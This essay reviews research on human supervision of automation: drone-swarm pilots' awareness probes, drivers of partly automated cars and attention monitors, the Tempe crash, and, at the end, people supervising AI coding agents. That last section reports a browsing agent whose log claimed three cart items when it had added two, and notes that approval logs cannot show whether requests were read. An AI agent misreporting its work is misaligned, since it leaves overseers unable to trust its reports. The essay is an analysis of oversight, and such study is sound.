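The weather report was easy to overlook. In the first session's version, the wind entry changed from 16012KT to 17022KT, a rise in wind speed from 12 to 22 knots, a little over two minutes into the last part of the session. At 4 minutes 30 seconds, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer to a probe that they could get right only if they had already paused the system. At 8 minutes, three of them were still wrong.

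The gaze totals do not reveal this failure. The six pilots made 435 fixations on the weather text during this part of the first session, against an average of 87 in each of the other parts. Much of the increase may have come from the pilots who noticed the change. Adams and colleagues suggest that the others did not notice it, but do not report whether those pilots looked at the new text. If they looked and did not react, they resembled the 747-400 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and let the aircraft miss its descent. If they never looked, a brighter display or an alert would be the obvious remedy.

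This was also the best opportunity in the experiment to apply a required-check standard. Pilots needed to look at the weather text soon after it changed, recognise that the wind was too strong, and pause. The times from the change to the first look and from that look to the pause would have shown whether each pilot was slow to look or slow to pause after looking.

### Why the probe scores were so high

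Pilots answered 92.6% of probes correctly in the first session and 96.3% in the second. Scores this high create a ceiling effect, so the test cannot be used to detect differences in knowledge between pilots or a drop in knowledge under harder conditions.

Each part of a session had the same three probes at the same times. At 2 minutes, the researchers asked which aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic display was the most erratic (level 2). At 4 minutes 30 seconds, they asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes (level 3). At 8 minutes, they asked whether the pilot expected the system's operability to change in the next two minutes (level 3).

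If no encounter aircraft was present, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display as an answer to the first question. The correct answer to the other two was always "No", although in the weather part that answer counted only if the pilot had already paused. A pilot who named any aircraft and then said "No" twice would therefore have scored at least 14 out of 18 (78%) in each session without understanding the traffic or the weather.

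The other four probes were the first question in each of the two encounter parts and the last two questions after the weather changed. Pilots answered these correctly 67% of the time in the first session and 88% in the second. Even these figures may overstate the pilots' awareness, because the single crewed aircraft appeared at 2 minutes 28 seconds on average, so it was often not yet there when the researchers asked about it.

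Only four probes could have revealed a problem, so even a substantial loss of awareness would barely have lowered the overall score. If the larger fleet had made pilots 20 percentage points less likely to answer those four correctly, the overall score would have fallen by only 4.4 points, or less than one answer per session.

None of the questions were about the drones, so they were also a poor test of the claim about drone numbers. A pilot could have lost track of most of the fleet and still scored 100%. Adams and colleagues could reply that the job does not require tracking each drone, and Senaratne and colleagues support this with their conclusion that a task needs less awareness when the robots are capable. But the pilots did have to judge crewed aircraft in relation to the drones. A probe such as "How many drones are within a mile of this aircraft?" would have tested knowledge that could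 plausibly get worse with a larger fleet.

The two level 3 questions were partly about the pilots' own intentions, since only the pilot could pause the system. A pilot who had missed the bad weather could truthfully say they did not expect to change anything. The researchers therefore marked "No" as wrong if the system was still running, but their rule also failed pilots who had seen the weather and answered "Yes" because they were about to pause. The probes in the weather part therefore measured whether the pilot had acted. The lack of level 1 probes made this problem worse, because a question about the current wind speed would have shown whether the pilots had read the new report.

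The researchers recorded how long pilots took to answer but did not report the times. These might have revealed differences that the scores could not, as answer times do in SPAM.

### Comparing 30 drones with 76

Accuracy was higher with more drones, but every pilot had the larger fleet second. By then they had seen one change of weather and answered 18 probes, and Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning. Practice could have hidden a harmful effect of the larger fleet, so half the pilots should have started with it. The researchers also briefed later pilots, but not the first two, on roughly when to expect the weather update.

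Six pilots are also too few to rule out a difference. Comparing each pilot's own scores across conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a very large effect. The researchers calculated an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect with six pilots, but that figure applies to interactions between factors in repeated measurements and is of little use for judging a simple comparison of probe scores.

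The workload results are somewhat stronger evidence because they did not depend on the probes. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 marks overload, body-worn sensors put average workload at 28.5 and 29.4 in the two first-session groups and 29.2 in the second session. Pilots' own ratings fell from 24.0 and 20.8 to 18.4. The questionnaire's minimum was 14.3, so these ratings could not have fallen much further, but they could have risen considerably if the larger fleet had felt much harder. Again, practice may have offset some of the extra work.

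### Is the number of drones a poor predictor?

Adams and colleagues argue that the number of drones matters little when the drones are reliable. If the drones respond to problems by themselves, the pilot mainly watches the airspace instead of managing each drone. Fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, has practically no limit if the drones almost never need attention. Pausing the system also takes the same effort with 30 drones as with 90.

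The researchers had expected some increase in workload from scanning more drones. They modelled it as

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n),

where a is the workload from one drone and n is the number in flight. Because of the logarithm, each extra drone adds less than the one before. Going from 30 to 90 drones raises w by about 20%, whereas a model that added the same amount for each drone would triple it. The full model, which also included the encounters, the weather and the probes, predicted overload on average in both sessions. The sensors detected no overload and no general increase with the larger fleet.

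Sadler and Brandt's slides on NASA's drone research give the older view that controlling several drones considerably increases workload and lowers situational awareness. They also note that the number of drones a person can handle depends largely on automation and task load. The two positions are therefore closer than "debunk" implies, and they differ mostly on how much of the pilot's work still grows with fleet size.

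Evidence from other tasks supports Adams and colleagues' point that fleet size alone does not show how hard a job is. In Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, pilots supervised four aircraft fighting a simulated wildfire while following radio instructions. They managed complex situations, but their performance deteriorated when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two arrived at once from distant places. Supervising these four aircraft was apparently more demanding than supervising 76 delivery drones. Fleet size can still matter within a job, since eight firefighting aircraft would probably be harder to supervise than four. Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in a military field exercise with more than 100 vehicles, the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold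 for a few minutes.

The m:N Working Group (2025), which studies how teams can supervise several aircraft, summarised a talk in which Adams said that workload and performance depend mainly on communication requirements, not on the number of aircraft. The Wing experiment had removed most communication. Pilots did not talk to staff at the bases, and only 114 of their nearly 62,000 fixations were on the chat window. In real operations, a larger fleet may mean more bases, staff and calls. The number of drones would then affect the pilot indirectly, in a way the experiment could not detect.

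Drone failures, which the experiment did not include, also become more frequent as the fleet grows, provided the drones are equally reliable. If each drone needs human help once in every 100 hours of flight, a pilot with 30 drones would have to help about once every 3.3 hours, and a pilot with 200 would have to help every half hour. Two drones would also be more likely to need help at the same time in the larger fleet.

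In a related modelling paper from the same group, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) also found that the number of delivery drones had a small effect on workload and that other visual and cognitive demands mattered more. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to be harder on pilots, such as the size and geographical diversity of the area and the density of drones within it. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published its results. If the same kinds of measures show clear differences in the second phase, the lack of a difference in the first will be more convincing.

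### Monitoring hazards on the ground and in the air

In a Cranfield University experiment reported in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff monitored a single vehicle, which was a simulated self-driving car in some trials and an autonomous drone in others. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it. They could approach the car from 8 positions, all at ground level, and the drone from 14 positions at three different heights.

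Participants monitored each vehicle in three ways: with camera views on screens, with a vest that vibrated to indicate where a hazard was, and with both. In the vest-only trials, the screens were off. Each participant completed three trials with each combination of vehicle and monitoring method, for a total of 18. After each trial, they filled in the ten-item version of SART and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

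| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART score, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| SART score, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| SART understanding, car | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| SART understanding, drone | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. Both vest conditions raised SART scores compared with screens alone and did not significantly change workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone can support awareness of hazards.

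Averaged over the three interfaces, the SART score was 3.8 points lower for the drone than for the car, mostly because participants rated the drone task as more demanding. Higher ratings of demand lowered the score by 4.6 points and lower ratings of understanding lowered it by 1.8, while higher ratings of available attention raised it by 2.6. The SART scores may therefore partly reflect workload, as critics of the technique would expect. Ratings of demand also correlated with workload in all six conditions, at 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of a stable link between awareness and workload, but it could simply mean that the two questionnaires measure much the same thing.

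The drone trials also differed from the others in several ways at once. They had more possible hazard positions, added height and required participants to interpret a more complicated pattern of vibrations. The experiment therefore suggests that supervising a single vehicle can feel harder in more complex surroundings, but it does not show which of these differences was responsible.

Wang and colleagues measured awareness by self-rating. Before each questionnaire, participants also said aloud how many hazards there had been, where they were and in what order they had appeared. Checking these answers against the simulation's record would have been a better test, but the paper does not report how accurate they were. People who wore the vest with the screens off gave higher overall ratings than those with screens alone, but not significantly higher ratings of understanding. The spoken answers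 could show whether they located the hazards more accurately or whether a few clear vibrations made them more confident than four camera views did.

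## Drivers of partly automated cars

Wing's pilots supervise drones as a job. Millions of drivers do similar work with little or no training, because their cars can steer and brake by themselves but still need someone to watch the road. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The car stays in its lane, holds a chosen speed and slows down for traffic ahead. The driver remains responsible throughout, and has to notice anything the car may not handle and take over if necessary. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28% of cars newly registered worldwide in 2024 had such a system.

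Partly automated cars monitor proxies for attention, such as hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, because they cannot stop on the motorway while the driver answers SA probe questions. They warn the driver when these signs are missing, so drivers can learn what satisfies the check, something the swarm operators and airline pilots had no reason to do.

### Drivers who looked ahead and still crashed

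*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either a balloon model of a stationary car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could see the obstacle briefly on a bend when they were 14 seconds away, but the lead car then hid it until they were about 3 seconds away.

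| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief request to supervise | Two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | Half-hour class on what the car could not detect |
| Reminders | None | To look at the road | To look at the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel |
| Car braked for the obstacle | Yes | No | No |
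| Drivers who hit it | None | 5 (31%) | 16 (27%) |

Drivers who received no reminders supervised the car badly. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked.

The reminders corrected most of this. In Experiment 2, a person in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a warning when, for example, the driver looked away for 3.4 seconds without a break. No driver in that experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers looked ahead 93% of the time with reminders (Experiments 2 and 3) and 76% without them.

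Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers with reminders (28%) hit the obstacle. Holding the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers who were reminded to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 in Experiment 3 who were not.

Most of the drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 said afterwards that they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several drivers had expected the car to act, and one explained doing nothing "because I trusted the car". Drivers who crashed in Experiments 2 and 3 rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

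Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers were looking ahead but expected the car to brake or steer around the obstacle, and when it did neither, they had no time left to act. In Endsley's terms, this is a failure of projection (level 3), in which the drivers misjudged the automation. It resembles the case of the airline pilots who looked at a mode label and did not react.

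Drivers in Experiment 3 had been told in a class that the car did not detect objects on the road, but Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving outweighed this. In Experiment 2, the car had an earlier failure, drifting into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer back, and five later hit the bag. In AutoCAMS, an early failure had made people much less likely to follow wrong advice. One possible reason for the difference is that the drifting car returned to its lane by itself if the driver did nothing, so some drivers may have concluded that it could correct its own mistakes.

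The paper's subtitle describes the drivers as having their "eyes on threat", which overstates the data, because the researchers coded only whether a driver was looking along the car's path. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the lead car swerved, although they had been looking ahead when the obstacle was visible on the bend. Some may have looked without seeing it, a failure of perception that would have lost them 11 seconds of warning.

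In Experiment 3, drivers who crashed were also more likely to look away. About 6 of the 16 did so at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Looking away may have contributed to some crashes, or drivers who trusted the car may have been more likely both to look away and to let it handle the obstacle.

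The trust ratings are hard to interpret because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a bag without braking has a reason to say they trusted the car. Two of the five who hit the bag in Experiment 2 said they had decided not to intervene, and some remarked that hitting it in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. But the balloon car was a more serious obstacle, and in Experiment 3 the same number of drivers hit it as hit the bag (8 of 30 each).

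No group drove manually, so the experiments cannot show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. Every driver who faced the obstacle had reminders, automatic braking or both, so the reminders may have prevented some crashes. The result still shows that a driver can meet every requirement of a gaze monitor and a hands-on-wheel monitor but fail to act in time.

### The crash in Tempe

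On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing a system in the car that did all the driving on fixed routes, which is more than partial automation does. But the operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over when necessary, as a Level 2 driver does. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

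| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | First detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, after which an attentive driver would normally see her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
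| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator in real emergencies. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests.

The board calculated when an attentive driver would have needed to respond, which amounts to a required-check standard for this stretch of road. It concluded that the driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or about 2 seconds before impact. This estimate looks cautious. At the deceleration the board used (0.92 g), the car would have taken about 2.2 seconds to stop but travelled only about 70 feet, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at full speed. A driver could therefore have started braking almost a second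 later than the board calculated, but the operator looked up too late by either estimate.

The operator's behaviour in the few seconds before impact was typical of the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

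Investigators needed other records to find out what the driver was looking at, because it would have been hard to tell from gaze direction alone whether she was looking at her phone or at the tablet mounted just above it. The phone was outside the camera's view, and she said she had been attending to the tablet, which displayed information about the automation. The tablet's log contained no alerts or touches near the time of the crash, while records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive.

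The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That label is fair here because she looked down for far longer at a time than the task allowed, but it can be unfair when nobody has established how often a person needed to look.

The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings. When they watched some between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators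 found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber therefore had good evidence of inattention and did not use it. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that immediately send an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

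The Tempe operator was not looking at the road, which is enough to explain why she did not respond. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, some drivers crashed even though most were looking. A gaze-monitoring camera would have detected the Tempe operator's behaviour early in the trip, but would have shown little wrong with many of the drivers who hit the garbage bag.

### How cars check attention

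AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) divides monitoring systems into direct ones, which use a camera facing the driver, and indirect ones, which do not. Around 2017 nearly all were indirect. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared cars from seven manufacturers and found that most used steering to assess attention. Only General Motors used a driver-facing camera, and Infiniti's system did not appear to respond to inattention at all.

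The usual indirect method of monitoring the driver is a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel. The driver has to move the wheel slightly, because a hand resting on it without pushing produces no signal. Some cars have a touch sensor in the wheel instead. Cameras estimate the direction of the eyes or, less precisely, of the head.

| Check | An inattentive driver can pass by | An attentive driver can fail by |
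|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Nudging the wheel with a knee while reading | Holding the wheel still on a straight road |
| Touch | Holding the wheel while looking at a phone | Watching the road with both hands off the wheel |
| Camera | Facing the road while thinking about something else | Wearing sunglasses that hide the eyes |

Torque sensors often give false alarms, and drivers trying to prevent them can switch off the automation by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver describes how hard this is to avoid with Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. To show that their hands are on the wheel, the driver has to push it hard enough to prevent a warning but not so hard that Autopilot returns control to them.

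Cameras also make mistakes. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with a monitoring camera. Of those who used the camera, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and drivers considered some of the alerts false. Their opinions are an imperfect check on the camera, because drivers may not realise they were distracted.

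Cameras have an advantage over steering-wheel sensors because drivers must look at the road to avoid a hazard, while a slight push on the wheel contributes almost nothing to safety. But a camera system that relies on head direction when it cannot track the eyes can miss a driver who faces forward and looks down at a phone. Eye tracking, however accurate, also cannot measure what the driver expects the car to do.

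### A month of reminders

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers respond to such checks over time. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

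Autopilot monitored drivers by measuring steering torque. The car also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. When Autopilot detected no force on the wheel for long enough, a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car began to beep. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could end the warnings by nudging the wheel, turning a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

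They received 3,858 reminders in total. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage, and 16 led to a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. The table shows how the pattern changed.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

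First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent, while escalations fell by 64%. The last row suggests that drivers' behaviour changed by more than 26%. In the first week, most reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it. If the percentages apply to all reminders, those that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 per 1,000 miles (20% of 262) to about 189 (57% of 331), while those that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. Drivers were apparently learning to avoid unnecessary reminders but also taking their hands off the wheel much more often.

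Drivers also spent more time with no hands on the wheel around first-stage reminders, with the share rising by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the central screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. After a reminder ended, drivers who took their hands off the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

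The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it, because many looked at the central screen. Afterwards the figure rose again to 74%. A false alarm from the torque sensor could therefore reduce the attention of a driver who was already watching the road.

These figures describe only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side of them. Drivers may have been more or less attentive during the rest of each trip. About a third of the first-stage reminders had no usable gaze data, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Only 14 drivers took part, 12 of them men, so the changes may differ in size for other people. The fall in escalations is especially uncertain because there were only 38 in the first week and 9 in the last.

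### Learning to attend or learning to satisfy the monitor

Mueller and colleagues consider these results mixed. Drivers responded to the reminders and had fewer long lapses, which matters because crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away from the road. But lapses long enough to trigger a first warning became more common, and drivers used the time before the warnings escalated for other activities. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, emphasises this second effect. He argues that if a car teaches drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

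There is stronger evidence that drivers were learning to satisfy the monitor than that they were learning to pay attention. If they had been learning to pay attention, they should have kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road for longer after each reminder. Instead, they took their hands off the wheel sooner and looked away more. The fall in escalations fits either explanation, because a driver can prevent one by nudging the wheel, even without looking up.

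It is less certain that the reminders caused the growing distraction. People may relax as they get used to an automated car, and the study had no group without reminders. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week study of 29 people using Volvo's Pilot Assist, also found more distraction and hands-free driving with automation than in manual driving. These behaviours became more common in the second half of the month in two of its three groups and were common from the start in the third. The reminders may therefore have slowed the decline in attention.

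*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers over 14 months and 354,768 miles with a different Level 2 system, which also had driver monitoring. The drivers responded quickly to reminders and showed no sign of learning to ignore them. These findings need not contradict the IIHS results, because the drivers in the Tesla study also kept responding to reminders. They took about as long to put a hand back on the wheel in the fourth week (2.8 seconds) as in the first. High compliance shows that a warning still works as a signal, but it doesn't measure how attentive drivers are between warnings.

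Requiring a proxy can also make it less informative. Suppose drivers are attentive 80% of the time. Without reminders, they hold the wheel 90% of the time when attentive and 30% of the time when not. If a driver is holding the wheel, the probability that they are attentive is

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 92%.

Now the car begins to demand hands on the wheel, and the figures rise to 95% and 80%. The probability becomes

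(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 83%.

A hand on the wheel used to be useful evidence of attention, but now it barely raises the chance that a driver is attentive above the 80% one could have assumed without checking. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general and is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to produce it for its own sake. How much it loses depends on how easily they can produce it without the thing it is meant to indicate. Drivers can nudge the wheel in a moment without paying attention to the road. Looking at the road is harder to separate from attending to it, although Victor and colleagues' drivers show that it is possible to look without attending.

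The requirement may still be worthwhile. If it raised the share of attentive driving from 80% to 90%, the roads would be safer even though the sensor revealed less about each driver. But to prove the improvement, the manufacturer would need a test that did not rely on the sensor, such as a harmless staged event that only an attentive driver would respond to.

### What regulators and safety raters require

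European rules on driver monitoring have shifted from checking drivers' hands to checking where they look. Nkusi and colleagues explain that earlier systems were approved under UN Regulation No. 79 and typically checked whether the driver was holding the wheel. For new approvals, UN Regulation No. 171 requires the car to detect when the driver looks away, using the driver's eyes or, as a fallback, head position. A car that does this can allow hands-free driving.

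The European Union separately requires a distraction warning even when the driver is steering. The rule has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has no legal power but awards points for driver monitoring, and does not score hands-on detection separately. The main time limits are:

| Source | The car should warn the driver after |
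|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | 5 seconds of continuously looking away from the road |
| Euro NCAP | A total of 10 seconds looking away within 30 seconds |
| EU distraction warning | 3.5 seconds of looking down above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds at 20–50 km/h |

Each limit still allows the kind of learning seen in the Tesla study. In the system that Nkusi and colleagues built to these standards, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds cancelled a warning for a single long look away. If this were the only rule, a driver could spend 96% of the time not watching the road by repeatedly looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds. Euro NCAP's cumulative limit prevents that, and after its warning the driver must look at the road for 2 seconds. But it still allows a driver to look away for almost a third of the time.

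The Tempe operator looked down for 34% of her trip. Her longest looks would have broken all three limits, and repeated warnings might have stopped her from using the phone. During her final look, however, a warning after 5 seconds would have come about 1 second before impact, when she was already looking up. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, perhaps just in time for her to react quickly and brake hard.

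The United States has no comparable federal standard for monitoring drivers of partly automated cars, and has relied mainly on investigations. After a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense how engaged drivers are, but it cannot order them to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, investigated crashes involving Autopilot and concluded that the system's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked.

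That month NHTSA also began investigating Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors drivers with a camera, after fatal collisions with stationary vehicles. The insurers' institute began rating the safeguards of partial automation systems in 2024. It rated only one of the first 14 systems "acceptable" and none "good".

### Whether camera monitoring improves responses

Victor and colleagues found that gaze reminders improve drivers' gaze. It is less clear whether the reminders also improve responses to hazards, and the newest experiments give little reason to be confident that they do.

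Nkusi and colleagues tested 45 people in a driving simulator with a hands-free system that followed the UN and Euro NCAP time limits. Each person completed five 25-minute drives through a city, a day or two apart, with a phone holder and a tablet for videos and quizzes within reach. In one of two studies, the car sometimes reached a limit of its abilities and gave the driver four seconds' warning to take over. In the other, it gave no such warnings. Both studies included silent failures, in which the display showed that the system was working but the car did not respond properly to the traffic.

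The researchers describe the number of critical responses to these failures as alarming and conclude that current monitoring may not be enough to keep such systems safe in cities. Experiencing the system's limits made drivers' trust more realistic, helped them keep monitoring and improved their interventions. This fits Victor and colleagues' emphasis on expectation, since a driver who has seen a takeover request has reason to doubt that the car can handle everything. Nkusi and colleagues recommend combining warnings about system limits with reminders based on the driver's recent gaze.

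Every driver had camera monitoring, so the results do not show that it was useless. Drivers might have responded even worse without it. The study may also have encouraged inattention, since the researchers asked participants to make their journey as comfortable as possible and nobody could get hurt in the simulator.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) compared how 48 drivers responded to hazards in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers met pedestrians and oncoming cars that might or might not cross their path. They drove both manually and with hands-free automation, by day and after dark. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect hazards, so they had no reason to expect it to brake. When driving manually, most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, but with automation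 they more often waited until it had.

Supervising drivers who wait before reacting to a hazard may have noticed it as early, and understood it as well, as manual drivers do. A manual driver who sees a pedestrian near the kerb can ease off the accelerator slightly. A supervising driver has to switch the automation off and soon back on, which is a reason to wait until they are sure they need to intervene. A late reaction endangers the pedestrian whatever its cause, but a gaze monitor could help only if the driver had not been looking.

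The evidence on hands-free driving is also mixed. An industry project published by VDA, the German car industry association, found that drivers using hands-free systems with gaze monitoring watched the road at least as much as drivers required to hold the wheel, and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. But Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with hands-on automation than with hands-off automation. For drivers who are watching the road, holding the wheel may save time only when there is no visible or audible sign that they need to intervene.

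To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers to automation with or without camera monitoring, let them use it for several weeks, and then stage a silent failure. They would also have to record whether each driver was looking at the hazard and ask afterwards what they had expected the car to do. If monitoring mainly prevented crashes by drivers who would otherwise have been looking away, it would be working as intended, but drivers who trusted the car too much would need a different intervention.

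One option is to keep drivers involved in steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Some of their cars kept the automation on when the driver adjusted the steering, while others switched it off. Owners of the first kind were 40–48% less likely to say they would leave their hands off the wheel in nerve-racking situations. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and the owners of different brands may have differed in other ways.

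A more radical option is not to ask people to supervise at all. Cabrall and colleagues list this first among six responses to the problem of keeping drivers engaged, but found it in fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed. Around 70% or more recommended supporting the driver's understanding or making better use of information from the task and surroundings. Victor and colleagues say manufacturers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the car only provides assistance.

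## People supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that are built on language models and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Someone might ask an agent to add a feature to a program, then supervise while it edits files and runs commands. As with a partly automated car, the agent does most of the work while the person remains responsible for the result.

### What the supervisor can see

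A coding agent gives its supervisor several things to look at. It may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. A running log lists its steps, and a "diff" shows which lines it proposes to add to or remove from each file. Afterwards there are usually test results and the agent's own summary.

Logs, summaries and tests can all mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that logged putting three items in a shopping cart when it had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A summary can repeat the same kind of mistake. Tests are more objective, but they cover only what someone thought to test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers nevertheless take test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

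Permission requests leave the clearest record, because the software can log every approval. But an approval does not show that anyone read the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Suppose Maria reads the script and approves the request after 40 seconds, while Leo, who is answering an email, approves the same request after 40 seconds without reading it. The log shows the same approval and delay for both. Even if Leo had read the request, he would not have known what it would run without opening the script.

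### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent run without asking for approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750.

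Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each step while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible and could be an efficient way to supervise, but the figures also fit a decline in oversight. The Decoder, a news site, wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they did leave 91% of turns uninterrupted.

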